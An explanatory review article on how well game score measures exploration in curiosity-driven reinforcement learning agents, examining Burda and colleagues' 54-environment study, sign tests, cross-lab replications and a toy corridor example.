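# Game score as a measure of exploration in curiosity-driven agents

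## What a curiosity-driven agent is and why its exploration is hard to grade

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. A curiosity-driven agent computes some or all of that reward itself, based on how new or how hard to predict its observations are. Researchers have often tested such agents in video games and graded them by the points they collect, even when the agents had no access to the points during training. This is convenient because most games already have a score, but the score does not necessarily measure exploration.

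### A game as a learning problem

In the Atari 2600 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches for treasure in a maze of chambers in an emperor's fortress, avoiding deadly creatures and collecting useful tools, according to the Farama Foundation's *MontezumaRevenge* documentation. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented the software that turns this game and dozens of others into reinforcement learning problems.

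At each step the agent receives an *observation*, by default one screen of 160 by 210 pixels. It responds with an *action*, one of 18 joystick inputs (three positions on each axis, with or without the button). The software returns a *reward*, typically the change in points since the previous frame. An *episode* runs from the reset of the game until the game ends. The *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so as to increase the expected sum of rewards,

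$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The *game score*, or episodic return, is the plain undiscounted sum of the game's own rewards over one episode.

This works well when rewards come often. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). An agent that presses buttons at random will rarely reach the first reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a game a hard exploration game. When Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues studied the game in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), most published agents averaged a score close to zero and never saw most of the 24 rooms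 on the first level.

### Reward from the game and reward from the agent

Curiosity is one answer to this shortage. The points are an *extrinsic* reward because the environment supplies them. An *intrinsic* reward is one the agent computes for itself. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the computation may use only what the agent observes in its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. A bonus for entering a new room would not qualify if it were read from the console's memory.

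Most systems add the two together:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is a weight that researchers usually hold fixed and tune by hand, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. In this role the intrinsic reward is an *exploration bonus*. It helps the agent get through long stretches without points, but the agent still learns to collect points. A *pure exploration agent* trains on $i_t$ alone, so its policy would develop in the same way if the game awarded no points.

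How the agent computes $i_t$ varies a good deal. The simplest method is to count. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$ (the condition of the game at one moment), the count bonus is

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

The agent receives a bonus of 1 for its first visit to a state, 1/2 for its fourth and 1/10 for its hundredth, so it gets more reward by going where it has seldom been. The bonus is one over the square root of the number of visits because uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks at roughly that rate. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the least evidence.

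Raw counts are of little use on game screens, because hardly any screen occurs twice in exactly the same form. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with a *pseudo-count*. They fit a model that assigns a probability $\rho$ to a screen, then ask what probability $\rho'$ the model would assign after seeing that screen once more. Treating the two numbers as ratios of counts gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

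If one more viewing raises a screen's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, and the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, pays for surprise instead. A neural network $\phi$ condenses each state into a list of numbers, its features. A second network, the forward model, takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next state, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The reward is the size of the mistake, with a scaling constant $\eta$:

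$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The agent gets the most reward where it cannot yet predict the results of its own actions. The design depends on predicting features rather than pixels. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict the pixels of each leaf, so an agent rewarded for pixel prediction error could watch the leaves forever. ICM therefore trains $\phi$ on a different task, inferring the agent's action from the features of the states before and after it. The leaves don't help with this task, so the features tend to omit them.

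Random Network Distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, does without any prediction of the future. It starts from a *target* network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. A *predictor* network $\hat f$ trains on the observations the agent has met and learns to reproduce the target's output. For an observation $x$ the reward is

$$i_t = \big\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

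The target's output has no meaning in itself. The method relies on neural networks making smaller errors on inputs similar to those they have trained on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar screen. The correct output depends only on the current screen, so chance events in the game don't make it impossible to predict, as they can with a forward model.

### Two proxies

Researchers who train a pure exploration agent and then report its score make two substitutions that are easy to confuse.

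In training, curiosity is a proxy for a reward that nobody designed. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) argues for intrinsic rewards on the grounds that writing a detailed reward by hand for every environment does not scale. In evaluation, the game score is a proxy for the quality of the agent's exploration, which nobody can measure directly.

A curiosity-driven agent is trained on a proxy for exploration, and it will settle on whatever behaviour earns the reward, intended or not. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction error may stay in front of a source of random noise. Game score has the same problem when it is the training reward. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a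 human player would take to be the point of the game.

A pure exploration agent never sees the game score, so it cannot learn to exploit it. If the agent does circle through a loop of small rewards, the loop must have been interesting for some reason other than the points. This is an advantage of using the score to grade exploration, but a limited one, because even when no agent exploits the score, it is a poor measure in any game where earning points and exploring do not go together.

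The score can also influence curiosity-driven agents indirectly. In many games survival earns points, so the signal that the game is over carries information about the score. Burda and colleagues withheld this signal from their agents in the large-scale study for that reason. Researchers can also introduce the score through their choice of intrinsic reward. If they choose among versions by comparing points, they will favour those that happen to earn points, even though no individual agent pursued points.

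When an agent trains on $e_t + \beta i_t$, points are part of its objective. A higher score than the same agent achieves without the bonus shows that the bonus helped it find points. This comparison is a fair test of how useful the bonus is for the task, but it gives little evidence of how much of the rest of the game the agent explored.

### What "explored well" could mean

Researchers need some grade to tell whether a new intrinsic reward improves on an old one, or on pressing buttons at random. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward serves as the grade, since the agent that collects more has done better. Intrinsic reward cannot be used this way. A count bonus and a prediction error have no common unit, and Burda and colleagues note that even the error within one method can vary greatly in scale between environments and during training. A low intrinsic reward is also ambiguous,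 because the agent may have explored so thoroughly that little remains to surprise it, or it may be standing in a corner that it has learned to predict perfectly.

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) complained that the field had no agreed procedure for evaluating agents that first train without extrinsic reward, and they introduced *URLB*, a benchmark for such agents. These agents are hard to evaluate partly because "explored well" has at least three meanings.

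One way to judge exploration is by how many states an agent reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, a good explorer would be one that gets into many rooms. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) uses a related quantity, input entropy, which is larger the more distinct observations an agent has met and the more evenly it has spread its time among them. States can be counted, but variety may be worthless, because a screen of random colours produces endless distinct observations even though there is nothing to learn from it.

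Exploration can mean learning how the environment works, measured by what the agent's experience reveals, including about things the agent never did. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) make this precise in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They ask whether the record of one policy's experience is enough to simulate, to any desired accuracy, the experience another policy would have had in the same environment.

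Their main example shows how far good exploration can diverge from variety. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action is a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then leaves the display dark. Playing keeps the display producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way. Inspection is the better exploration, because an agent that has inspected can generate the random display for itself, while an agent that plays can't tell, however long the alarm stays silent, whether it is late or will never ring. Yet when the count-based bonus is totalled over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises it chooses to play, because the display keeps supplying labels and the dark screen does not.

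Rewards for learning can also lead to poor exploration. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can either discover four unknown bits at once or discover three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Two of the four rewards for changes in belief that they compared favour the slower and poorer option, because several small changes add up to more reward than one large change. These results are theorems about perfect optimisers in tiny invented worlds. They show that an agent can fully maximise an intrinsic reward and still explore worse than it could have, but they don't show how often this happens with trained agents in real games.

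Exploration can be graded by how well it prepares an agent for later tasks. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent first gathers experience with no reward function. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function that an adversary may have picked, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records. Its exploration was good if it can do this for every reward function, which requires visiting every state that some policy could reach with more than negligible probability. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, whereas it grows only in proportion to the number of states when a single reward function is known in advance. The guarantee covers environments small enough to list state by state, which Atari games are not. For larger problems,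 Laskin and colleagues use a practical test in which the agent trains without extrinsic reward, gets 100,000 steps to adapt to a specific task, and is graded on that task.

Who explores best can depend on how exploration is defined. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) graded adults, children and trained agents on five exploration scores, and the adults averaged higher than the children on all except breadth.

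Game score comes closest to the third of these things but is not the same as it, because it measures performance on only one of the many tasks the same game could pose. Matusch and colleagues note that using a single predefined task limits what one can conclude about an agent's behaviour in general. Still, a game's design may make its score follow exploration closely. In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up a key earns points, and the key opens a door to rooms the agent has not seen, so a pure exploration agent's score rises as it gets further into the fortress. But Burda and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to keep interacting with the objects once this became repetitive, and its score did not stay consistently high, even though it had lost nothing it had learned about the fortress.

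Game score can also rank an agent that doesn't explore above agents that do. In the first Atari benchmarks, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best result in Tennis and a few other games came from a policy that did nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

It is unclear when a higher score means better exploration. Burda and colleagues, who used the score to grade curious agents in the large-scale study, cautioned that extrinsic reward is "just a proxy for pure exploration", since a game's rewards could be arbitrary and need not align with the way a curious agent explores.

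## The 54-environment experiment that graded curious agents by score

Burda and colleagues gave that warning in a study that trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and graded most of the agents by the points they earned. They wrote that nobody had yet systematically studied learning from intrinsic reward alone. In the abstract, they report "a high degree of alignment" between curiosity and the hand-designed rewards in many of the games. The agents outscored random play in most games, but the study has no separate measure of exploration to compare with the points.

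### Environments and training

Of the 54 environments, 48 were Atari games. The others were Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which both players learn, two tasks in the Roboschool physics simulator (juggling balls and moving a jointed robot called the Ant), and two three-dimensional mazes built with the Unity game engine. The agent saw only pixels in all of them. The researchers turned each screen grey, shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the agent the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way things are moving.

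The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of play under the current policy, then shifts the policy slightly towards actions that turned out better than expected. Burda and colleagues chose it because it needs little tuning. Most experiments collected each batch from 128 copies of the same game running in parallel, but the Roboschool and Unity environments used 32 copies and one large Mario experiment used 2,048. Each published curve averages three runs with different random seeds.

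The curiosity reward is close to that of ICM. A forward model assigns a probability to the features of the next observation, and the agent receives the *surprisal* of what it then sees:

$$i_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big).$$

If the model's prediction is a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance, the surprisal equals ICM's squared prediction error apart from a scale factor and a constant, so the program used the squared error as the reward. To keep the reward on a steady scale, the researchers divided it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted reward sum. They also let a random agent play each game for 10,000 steps and used the mean and spread of its observations to standardize the curious agent's input. The program recorded the game score throughout but did not use it in training.

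### Four feature spaces

The reward depends on what the forward model has to predict, so the study compared four choices of the features $\phi$. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact (few numbers, with irrelevant detail left out), sufficient (nothing important missing) and stable (unchanged during training, so the model has a fixed target). They expected that none of the four would be guaranteed to have all three properties.

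| Features | Where they come from | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The screen itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | A network whose random weights never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | A network that learns to compress screens so that another network can rebuild them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to infer the action from the screens before and after it | Yes | Maybe | No |

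Like RND, the random-features method uses an untrained network, but its forward model predicts that network's output for the next screen rather than the current one.

The researchers first ran all four kinds of agent on eight Atari games and Mario. Agents that predicted pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Autoencoder features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features. Only the random and inverse-dynamics agents went on to the full set of 48 games, so score had already helped determine which kinds of curiosity were tested there. Random features did better than expected. The researchers attribute this partly to the features' stability, and suggest that Atari screens may be simple enough for an untrained network to preserve what matters.

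### Removing the end-of-episode signal

Burda and colleagues withheld the game-over signal because it would reveal part of the task through the way PPO learns.

PPO maintains an estimate $V(s)$ of the discounted reward still to come from state $s$. In its simplest, one-step form, training moves the estimate towards the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-d_t)\,V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $d_t$ is the end-of-episode signal, equal to 1 on the step that ends the game and 0 on every other step. When $d_t$ is 1 the second term disappears, so the learner treats everything after death as worth nothing.

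Now suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, and nothing else. A game that lasts $T$ steps is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a game of 100 steps has a discounted return of about 63 and a game of 500 steps about 99. The agent therefore learns to prolong the game, and in Breakout the only way to do that is to return the ball, which breaks bricks and earns points. Burda and colleagues note that this reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, although it contains no information about bricks.

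A curiosity reward combined with the signal would have much the same effect. A squared error is never negative, and dividing it by a standard deviation does not change its sign, so every extra step alive adds something to the total. An agent could then score well because it was rewarded for surviving, even if it explored badly. Negative rewards would instead push the agent to end the game as soon as possible.

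Without the signal, the target is always $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the state that follows a death is the opening of the next game. Under the reward of 1 per step, every state has the same value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in the example, so the agent has no reason to avoid death. Under curiosity, an agent that dies loses only the difference between the surprises left in the current game and those available from a fresh start. The agent has usually seen the opening most often and predicts it best, and Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying for this reason. Survival can therefore still raise the score, but only when staying alive leads to something less predictable than starting again. Burda and colleagues write that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected this point.

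Points can also affect the curiosity reward through the screen. Where a game displays the score, the digits change whenever the agent earns points, and any change that the forward model fails to predict adds to the reward. Burda and colleagues describe shrinking and stacking the screens but don't mention masking the digits. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Mega-Reward*, did mask them when they ran the same kind of curious agent on 18 Atari games. They used it as a baseline for their own intrinsic reward, which an agent earns by gaining control over things on the screen.

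The masked agent still scored well. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022), which introduces another intrinsic reward, lists random-play scores for nine of the same 18 games. The score for Demon Attack is evidently a misprint, but the masked agent beat random play in all eight of the other games, so visible digits are unlikely to explain most of the effect. The comparison is rough because the random scores come from separate tests, and Song and colleagues gave their agents an extra input, a map of what the agent controls.

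### Results in the 48 Atari games

Most of the score curves rose during training. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The appendix gives slightly lower figures, about 71% and 67%, for most of training. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored those with random features in 55% of the games.

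A sign test gives an idea of how much luck could account for. It keeps only the winner in each game and asks how often a fair coin would produce so many wins. Three quarters of 48 games is 36, and if the games are independent, the chance of 36 or more wins is

$$P(X \ge 36) = \frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{k=36}^{48}\binom{48}{k} \approx 0.0004.$$

For random features, 70% is about 34 games, and the chance of getting at least that many by luck is about 0.003. The lower figures in the appendix correspond to about 34 and 32 games, with chances of 0.003 and 0.015, so luck is a poor explanation for any of these counts.

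Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the 48 Atari games, or about 26. A fair coin would give 26 or more wins about a third of the time, and one method would have needed to win 31 games to bring that chance below 5%. The Atari scores therefore give no good reason to prefer inverse-dynamics features to random ones.

Atari games are not independent, since many share a basic design, such as shooting at waves of enemies. If the 48 games carried only as much information as 24 independent ones, the same 75% share of wins would have a probability of about 0.01. If they carried only as much as 12, it would be about 0.07. The evidence for an advantage over random play therefore remains strong with considerable overlap between games, but weakens as the overlap grows.

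The test also ignores the size of each win, and with only three runs per game, a narrow win could be luck. Scores could differ greatly between runs. In a side experiment, Burda and colleagues added a small curiosity bonus to the game's own reward in five games with sparse rewards. In one of them, Venture, the average score over three runs was 416 with a standard error of 416. When no score is below zero, those two numbers can be equal only if one run scored, in this case about 1,248 points, and the other two got nothing.

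In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues remark that in some environments the agent "seems to minimize the return". They suggest that the points in a game may have little to do with exploration, or that the agent may have explored inefficiently. We can't tell from a low score alone whether the fault is in the measure or the agent.

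The appendix also reports the agent's best score and episode length for the eight selected games "to better measure the amount of exploration". Best score measures exploration better than average score does, because it still reflects a distant part of the game that the agent reached once before turning to something else. However, it counts only discoveries that earn points. In ordinary Pong, episode length kept growing after the score had levelled off, a sign that the agent was prolonging rallies instead of trying to win them.

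### Environments where points were no use

In the two-player version of Pong, a single learner controlled both paddles. Every point for one side was a loss for the other, so the score didn't measure how well the agent played. Burda and colleagues instead reported episode length as a sign of rally length. The rallies grew until they broke the emulator. After a certain number of steps, it began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to the controls, and the policy then collapsed.

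For the juggling task, the researchers changed Roboschool's Pong to have one paddle and two balls, and counted how often the balls bounced. The count rose as the agent learned to intercept the balls. Like rally length, it measures how much the agent interacts with a few objects. An agent could score highly on either measure by repeating one skill.

The Ant robot has eight joints and stands on a racetrack, and its standard reward is for distance covered along the track. A curious Ant may move in any direction, so this reward would undervalue its movement. Burda and colleagues gave no replacement number, but they report that something like walking emerged and refer readers to a video. They released gameplay videos for all 54 environments, which show behaviour that a score would miss, but a viewer's impression of purposeful movement is hard to compare with a baseline or another agent.

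For Super Mario Bros., the study also reported how many levels the agent discovered, which is a much closer measure of coverage than points. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. After the same number of network updates, it had got further than an agent trained on 128 copies, though each of its updates drew on 16 times as much play. Burda and colleagues say they were testing how far the agent could get, and they make no claim about how efficiently it used its experience.

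The two mazes provide no evidence about pure curiosity, because the published results come from agents that also received a reward of 1 for reaching the last of nine rooms. Agents trained on the room reward alone never found the goal. Agents with both rewards usually learned to reach it every time, though a television with changeable channels slowed them down considerably. These results are good evidence for curiosity as an exploration bonus. In the other 52 environments, the agents had no extrinsic reward, and game reward was used to grade them in 49.

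### How much alignment the results show

In the 2018 experiment, the curious agents failed to beat random play in a quarter or more of the Atari games, but some researchers now take the success of curiosity in Atari for granted. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites Burda and colleagues for the statement that in simpler environments like Atari, curiosity "can entirely obviate the need for extrinsic rewards". It contrasts these environments with Game Boy games, which it says an agent cannot clear by curiosity alone.

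It can also take very little to beat random play. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* reports scores in three games for ICM, whose curiosity reward uses inverse-dynamics features, when it trained on curiosity alone. The paper also gives scores for random play, human experts, and ICM trained on curiosity and points together.

| Game | Random play | ICM, curiosity only | ICM, curiosity and points | Human |
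|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 374.2 | 1,524.7 | 7,127.7 |
| Kangaroo | 52.0 | 557.0 | 12,922.7 | 3,035.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 412.7 | 2,787.0 | 6,951.6 |

The curiosity-only agent wins all three comparisons with random play. How much each win is worth becomes clearer on the relative scale that Song and colleagues use for their own agent,

$$S_{\text{relative}} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{benchmark}} - S_{\text{random}}},$$

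which is 0 for random play and 1 for a score equal to the benchmark. With human experts as the benchmark, the curiosity-only agent reaches about 0.02 in Alien, 0.17 in Kangaroo and 0.02 in Ms. Pac-Man. With the agent that also trained on points as the benchmark, it reaches 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, although that agent trained for twice as many steps. A sign test would count these as three wins out of three.

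Some wins are larger. In Breakout, Song and colleagues' curious agent, run with the score masked, averaged 145.3 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for human experts. Burda and colleagues were right that curiosity can sometimes match agents trained on the score. But the percentage of games won counts a large win like Breakout the same as a small one like Alien.

There is a more basic difficulty with reading these wins as evidence of exploration. Song and colleagues point out that grading reward-free agents by score may be an "ill-defined" problem. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ when the game's reward is $r$. If the game reversed the sign of every reward, the expected score would be

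$$J_{-r}(\pi) = -J_r(\pi).$$

A pure exploration agent never uses $r$ in training, so its policy would stay the same. It would visit the same places and learn the same things, so its exploration would not change. But every win over random play would become a loss, and 36 wins out of 48 would become at most 12.

Real designers do not reverse their points, and the 2018 result is evidence that they tend to put points where a curious agent will go. Burda and colleagues interpret it in roughly this way in their discussion, where they suggest that extrinsic reward in environments designed by humans is "perhaps often aligned" with the search for novelty. The results support this cautious wording better than they support the abstract's. They show how curiosity and game design fit together, and a different set of games could have given a different percentage with the same agents.

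Showing that score tracks exploration would have required a separate measure of exploration, such as the number of distinct places each agent reached, and its correlation with score. The study reports neither for its Atari agents. The rising curves show that agents tended to score higher as they trained on curiosity, but not how much more of the game they saw.

Other experiments give examples of what this extra evidence could be. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, an account of the work on RND, reports both score and rooms discovered for a large experiment on Montezuma's Revenge. The mean score over nine runs was about 10,000, and the agent discovered between 20 and 22 rooms in each run. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures how many novel states an agent finds in pure exploration tasks, and how much extrinsic reward it earns in tasks that have one.

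Stronger baselines would also help. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compares two curious agents with a random agent and an agent rewarded for unlocking achievements. The random agent does nothing 47.5% of the time, to match how often the human players acted. The other baseline agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, with small additions and deductions for changes in health. Most of the exploration measures are based on the same achievements, so this agent's results give an idea of what is attainable and make it harder to mistake a curious agent that barely beats random play for a success.

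### Later runs of the same agent

Later researchers have often used a version of the 2018 agent as a baseline for their own methods. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025) tested one on 18 Atari games in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*. It averaged 9,800 points in Atlantis, below the score of about 10,000 they gave for random play, so it repeated one of the failures that Burda and colleagues named.

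Santana and colleagues' own agent, also trained without points, averaged 47,540 in Atlantis, nearly five times the 2018 agent's score. This shows that an agent can earn points in Atlantis while ignoring them, so the 2018 agent's failure there probably comes from the agent rather than the game. However, Santana and colleagues count a death as the end of the game, which may restore the survival incentive that Burda and colleagues removed. The new agent's lead could come partly from responding better to that incentive.

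The 2018 agent's scores also vary widely between laboratories. The tests by Song and colleagues and by Santana and colleagues have eight games in common, and the agent scored higher in Song's version in all eight. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* gives random-play scores for five of them.

| Game | Random play | Curious agent, 2019 run | Curious agent, 2025 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210.0 | 1,003 | 110 |
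| Battle Zone | 2,360.0 | 4,625 | 1,900 |
| James Bond | 29.0 | 603 | 35 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 258.5 | 3,042 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 422.2 | 88 |

In the 2019 run the agent beats random play in all five games. In the 2025 run it loses three and barely wins the other two. The set-ups differ in many ways, including the extra input Song and colleagues supplied, how death was treated and how each group averaged its scores. Santana and colleagues also found that the original method of scaling observations typically made the policy collapse after 50 million training steps, but they kept it for comparison. Any of these could explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the number of games won against random play depends heavily on the implementation. The sign test does not account for this because it treats each game's winner as settled.

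*Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021) compares ICM with several other intrinsic rewards on 18 Atari games, again using points only for evaluation. It treats a random baseline as necessary to tell whether the agents have learned anything meaningful. The paper's own method came first in 15 of the 18 games but only matched random play in Solaris, Centipede and Time Pilot, so ranking first among curious agents may mean little. ICM's scores dropped significantly on games such as Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man with sticky actions, where the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

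Burda and colleagues have archived their code and the raw scores behind their comparison of four feature spaces on eight Atari games and Mario, so anyone can recheck that part of the study. Testing whether those scores reflected how much the agents explored would require new runs that also record where the agents went.

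## Why curiosity earns points in some games and not in others

A pure exploration agent seeks what it cannot yet predict and earns points only as a by-product. Its score therefore depends on whether the game puts points and new sights in the same places. Some games do this reliably, but in those that don't, the score has little to do with how well the agent explored.

### How novelty leads to points

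In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle into a wall of bricks. Each brick it hits disappears and adds to the score. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues explain why this suits a curious agent. Every game opens with the same uniform wall, and each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which the agent's forward model is less likely to have been trained on. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the forward model predicts very well. The agent therefore gets more curiosity reward by keeping the ball in play, which also raises its score.

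In Montezuma's Revenge, some of the things that curiosity leads the agent to happen to earn points. Taking a key and opening a door both do, and the doors lead to new rooms. In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues plotted the exploration bonus over an episode in which their agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The bonus jumped when the agent picked up an object, and also when it lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle.

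The score can lag well behind the exploration that produces it. Hou and colleagues tracked both in Montezuma's Revenge, using an agent trained on points and on an intrinsic reward for improvements in its predictions. The number of states the agent had visited grew steadily. Its intrinsic reward declined as the familiar area became predictable, then spiked at about 20 million steps, when it entered a new region. The agent scored substantial points only after that.

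The same level also shows a limit to the connection between curiosity and points. To finish it, the agent must enter a room behind two locked doors, so it has to save two keys by leaving two other doors shut, even though those are easier to find and would give points at once. The RND agent rarely did this. Opening the nearer doors gave it both points and something new, and the later rewards of either kind were too small to make saving the keys worthwhile.

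The screen in Super Mario Bros. shows only part of a level at a time. As Mario runs to the right, new ground, enemies and blocks scroll into view, while dying takes him back to scenery the agent already predicts well. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity in Level 1-1 and then moved them to other levels. The training helped in Level 1-2, which has similar colours. In Level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, it helped the agent with inverse-dynamics features but not the one with random features. A level's novelty to an agent therefore depends on the agent's features as well as on the level.

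In Bank Heist, the player drives through a series of cities, robs banks and avoids the police. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) points out that each city fills the screen with a different maze, so a curious agent gets a large reward for reaching the next one. To get there it has to survive and refuel, which requires destroying police cars and robbing banks. Both earn points, so an agent that seeks only new mazes also collects points.

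### Good design or longer survival

Burda and colleagues suggest a common reason for these connections. They compare game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, who are good at guiding people through a space. Designers arrange a game as a curriculum of challenges and reward progress through it, so an agent that seeks novelty follows much the same route they laid out for players.

Writing on game design gives this conjecture some support. In *Experiments in Motivating Exploratory Agents*, Khaleque, Cook and Gow (2024) note that the MDA framework (Mechanics, Dynamics, Aesthetics) includes discovery, the experience of a game as uncharted territory, among the aims of a game. They also draw on Costikyan's account of uncertainty in games, which includes hidden information. For example, a designer can cover part of a map in fog or block part of the view with a rock, so the player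 must move to find out what is there. Burda and colleagues cite both works.

This shows that designers often want players to explore, but not that they award points for it. A designer may prefer to reward speed, accuracy or endurance. Khaleque and colleagues name *Journey* and *Gone Home* among games where exploration is a key part of the experience, and neither keeps score. They also report that few researchers have studied how to evaluate automatically whether a game environment supports exploration. Their agents, which they tried in six levels, move toward features such as high ground, large objects and space hidden behind obstacles. The conjecture so far rests on examples, but researchers could test it by using a similar method to rate how well many games support exploration, then comparing the ratings with the scores of curious agents.

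There is a simpler explanation for at least some of the points. If a game pays out at a steady rate of $\lambda$ points per step, an episode of $T$ steps gives a score of

$$S = \lambda T.$$

Curious agents tend to avoid dying even without the end-of-episode signal, so the episode length $T$ grows and the score grows with it. This would happen even if the designers had arranged no curriculum. Curious agents outscore random play in most Atari games, which is consistent with either longer survival or a designed curriculum.

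But survival can't be the whole explanation. In Pong, the curious agent's episodes kept getting longer after its score had levelled off. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues trained some RND agents to count intrinsic reward only up to the end of the current game, and others to count it across games. The first group had more to lose by dying, so it should have scored higher if survival produced the points. Instead, it scored lower and found fewer rooms.

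Burda and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary player, Alice, attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If a game over meant the end of all future reward, Alice would be too cautious to try. In fact, she would lose only the time it takes to replay the familiar part. Some exploration requires an agent to risk a game over, and an agent that avoids game overs too strongly will miss it.

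The two explanations are harder to separate in Breakout, where hitting the ball keeps the agent alive, changes the pattern and earns the points. If survival alone explained the score, points per step would stay about the same as episodes got longer, whereas an agent moving through a curriculum could reach parts of the game where it scores more points per step. The large-scale study includes curves of score and episode length for eight Atari games, which would allow a rough check.

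### A corridor with coins

A small invented game shows how much an agent's score depends on where the points are. The game takes place in a corridor of 20 cells. The agent starts at the entrance, next to cell 1, and each episode lasts 40 steps. At each step it can move one cell forward, move one cell back or stand still. It collects a coin, worth one point, by stepping into the coin's cell.

Agent X explores two cells further in each episode, stopping at cell 2 in the first and at cell 20 in the tenth. Agent Y spends every episode stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2.

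Suppose first that every cell contains one coin, which does not come back until the next episode. The score then equals the number of different cells the agent entered in that episode. X scores 2, then 4, then 6, and reaches 20 in its tenth episode, while Y scores 2 every time.

If the only coin left is the one in cell 2, and it reappears every two steps, X gets 1 point because it enters cell 2 once on its way down the corridor. Y enters cell 2 on every even step up to step 40 and gets 20 points.

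| | Agent X, tenth episode | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Different cells entered | 20 | 2 |
| Score with one coin in every cell | 20 | 2 |
| Score with one reappearing coin in cell 2 | 1 | 20 |

The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed its behaviour. To see why, let $n(c)$ be the number of times the agent steps into cell $c$ during an episode, and $w(c)$ the value of the coin there. If an agent can collect each coin only once, the score is

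$$S_{\text{once}} = \sum_c w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[n(c) \ge 1],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the agent entered the cell at all and 0 if it did not. If the coins are always back in time for the next visit, the score is

$$S_{\text{repeat}} = \sum_c w(c)\,n(c).$$

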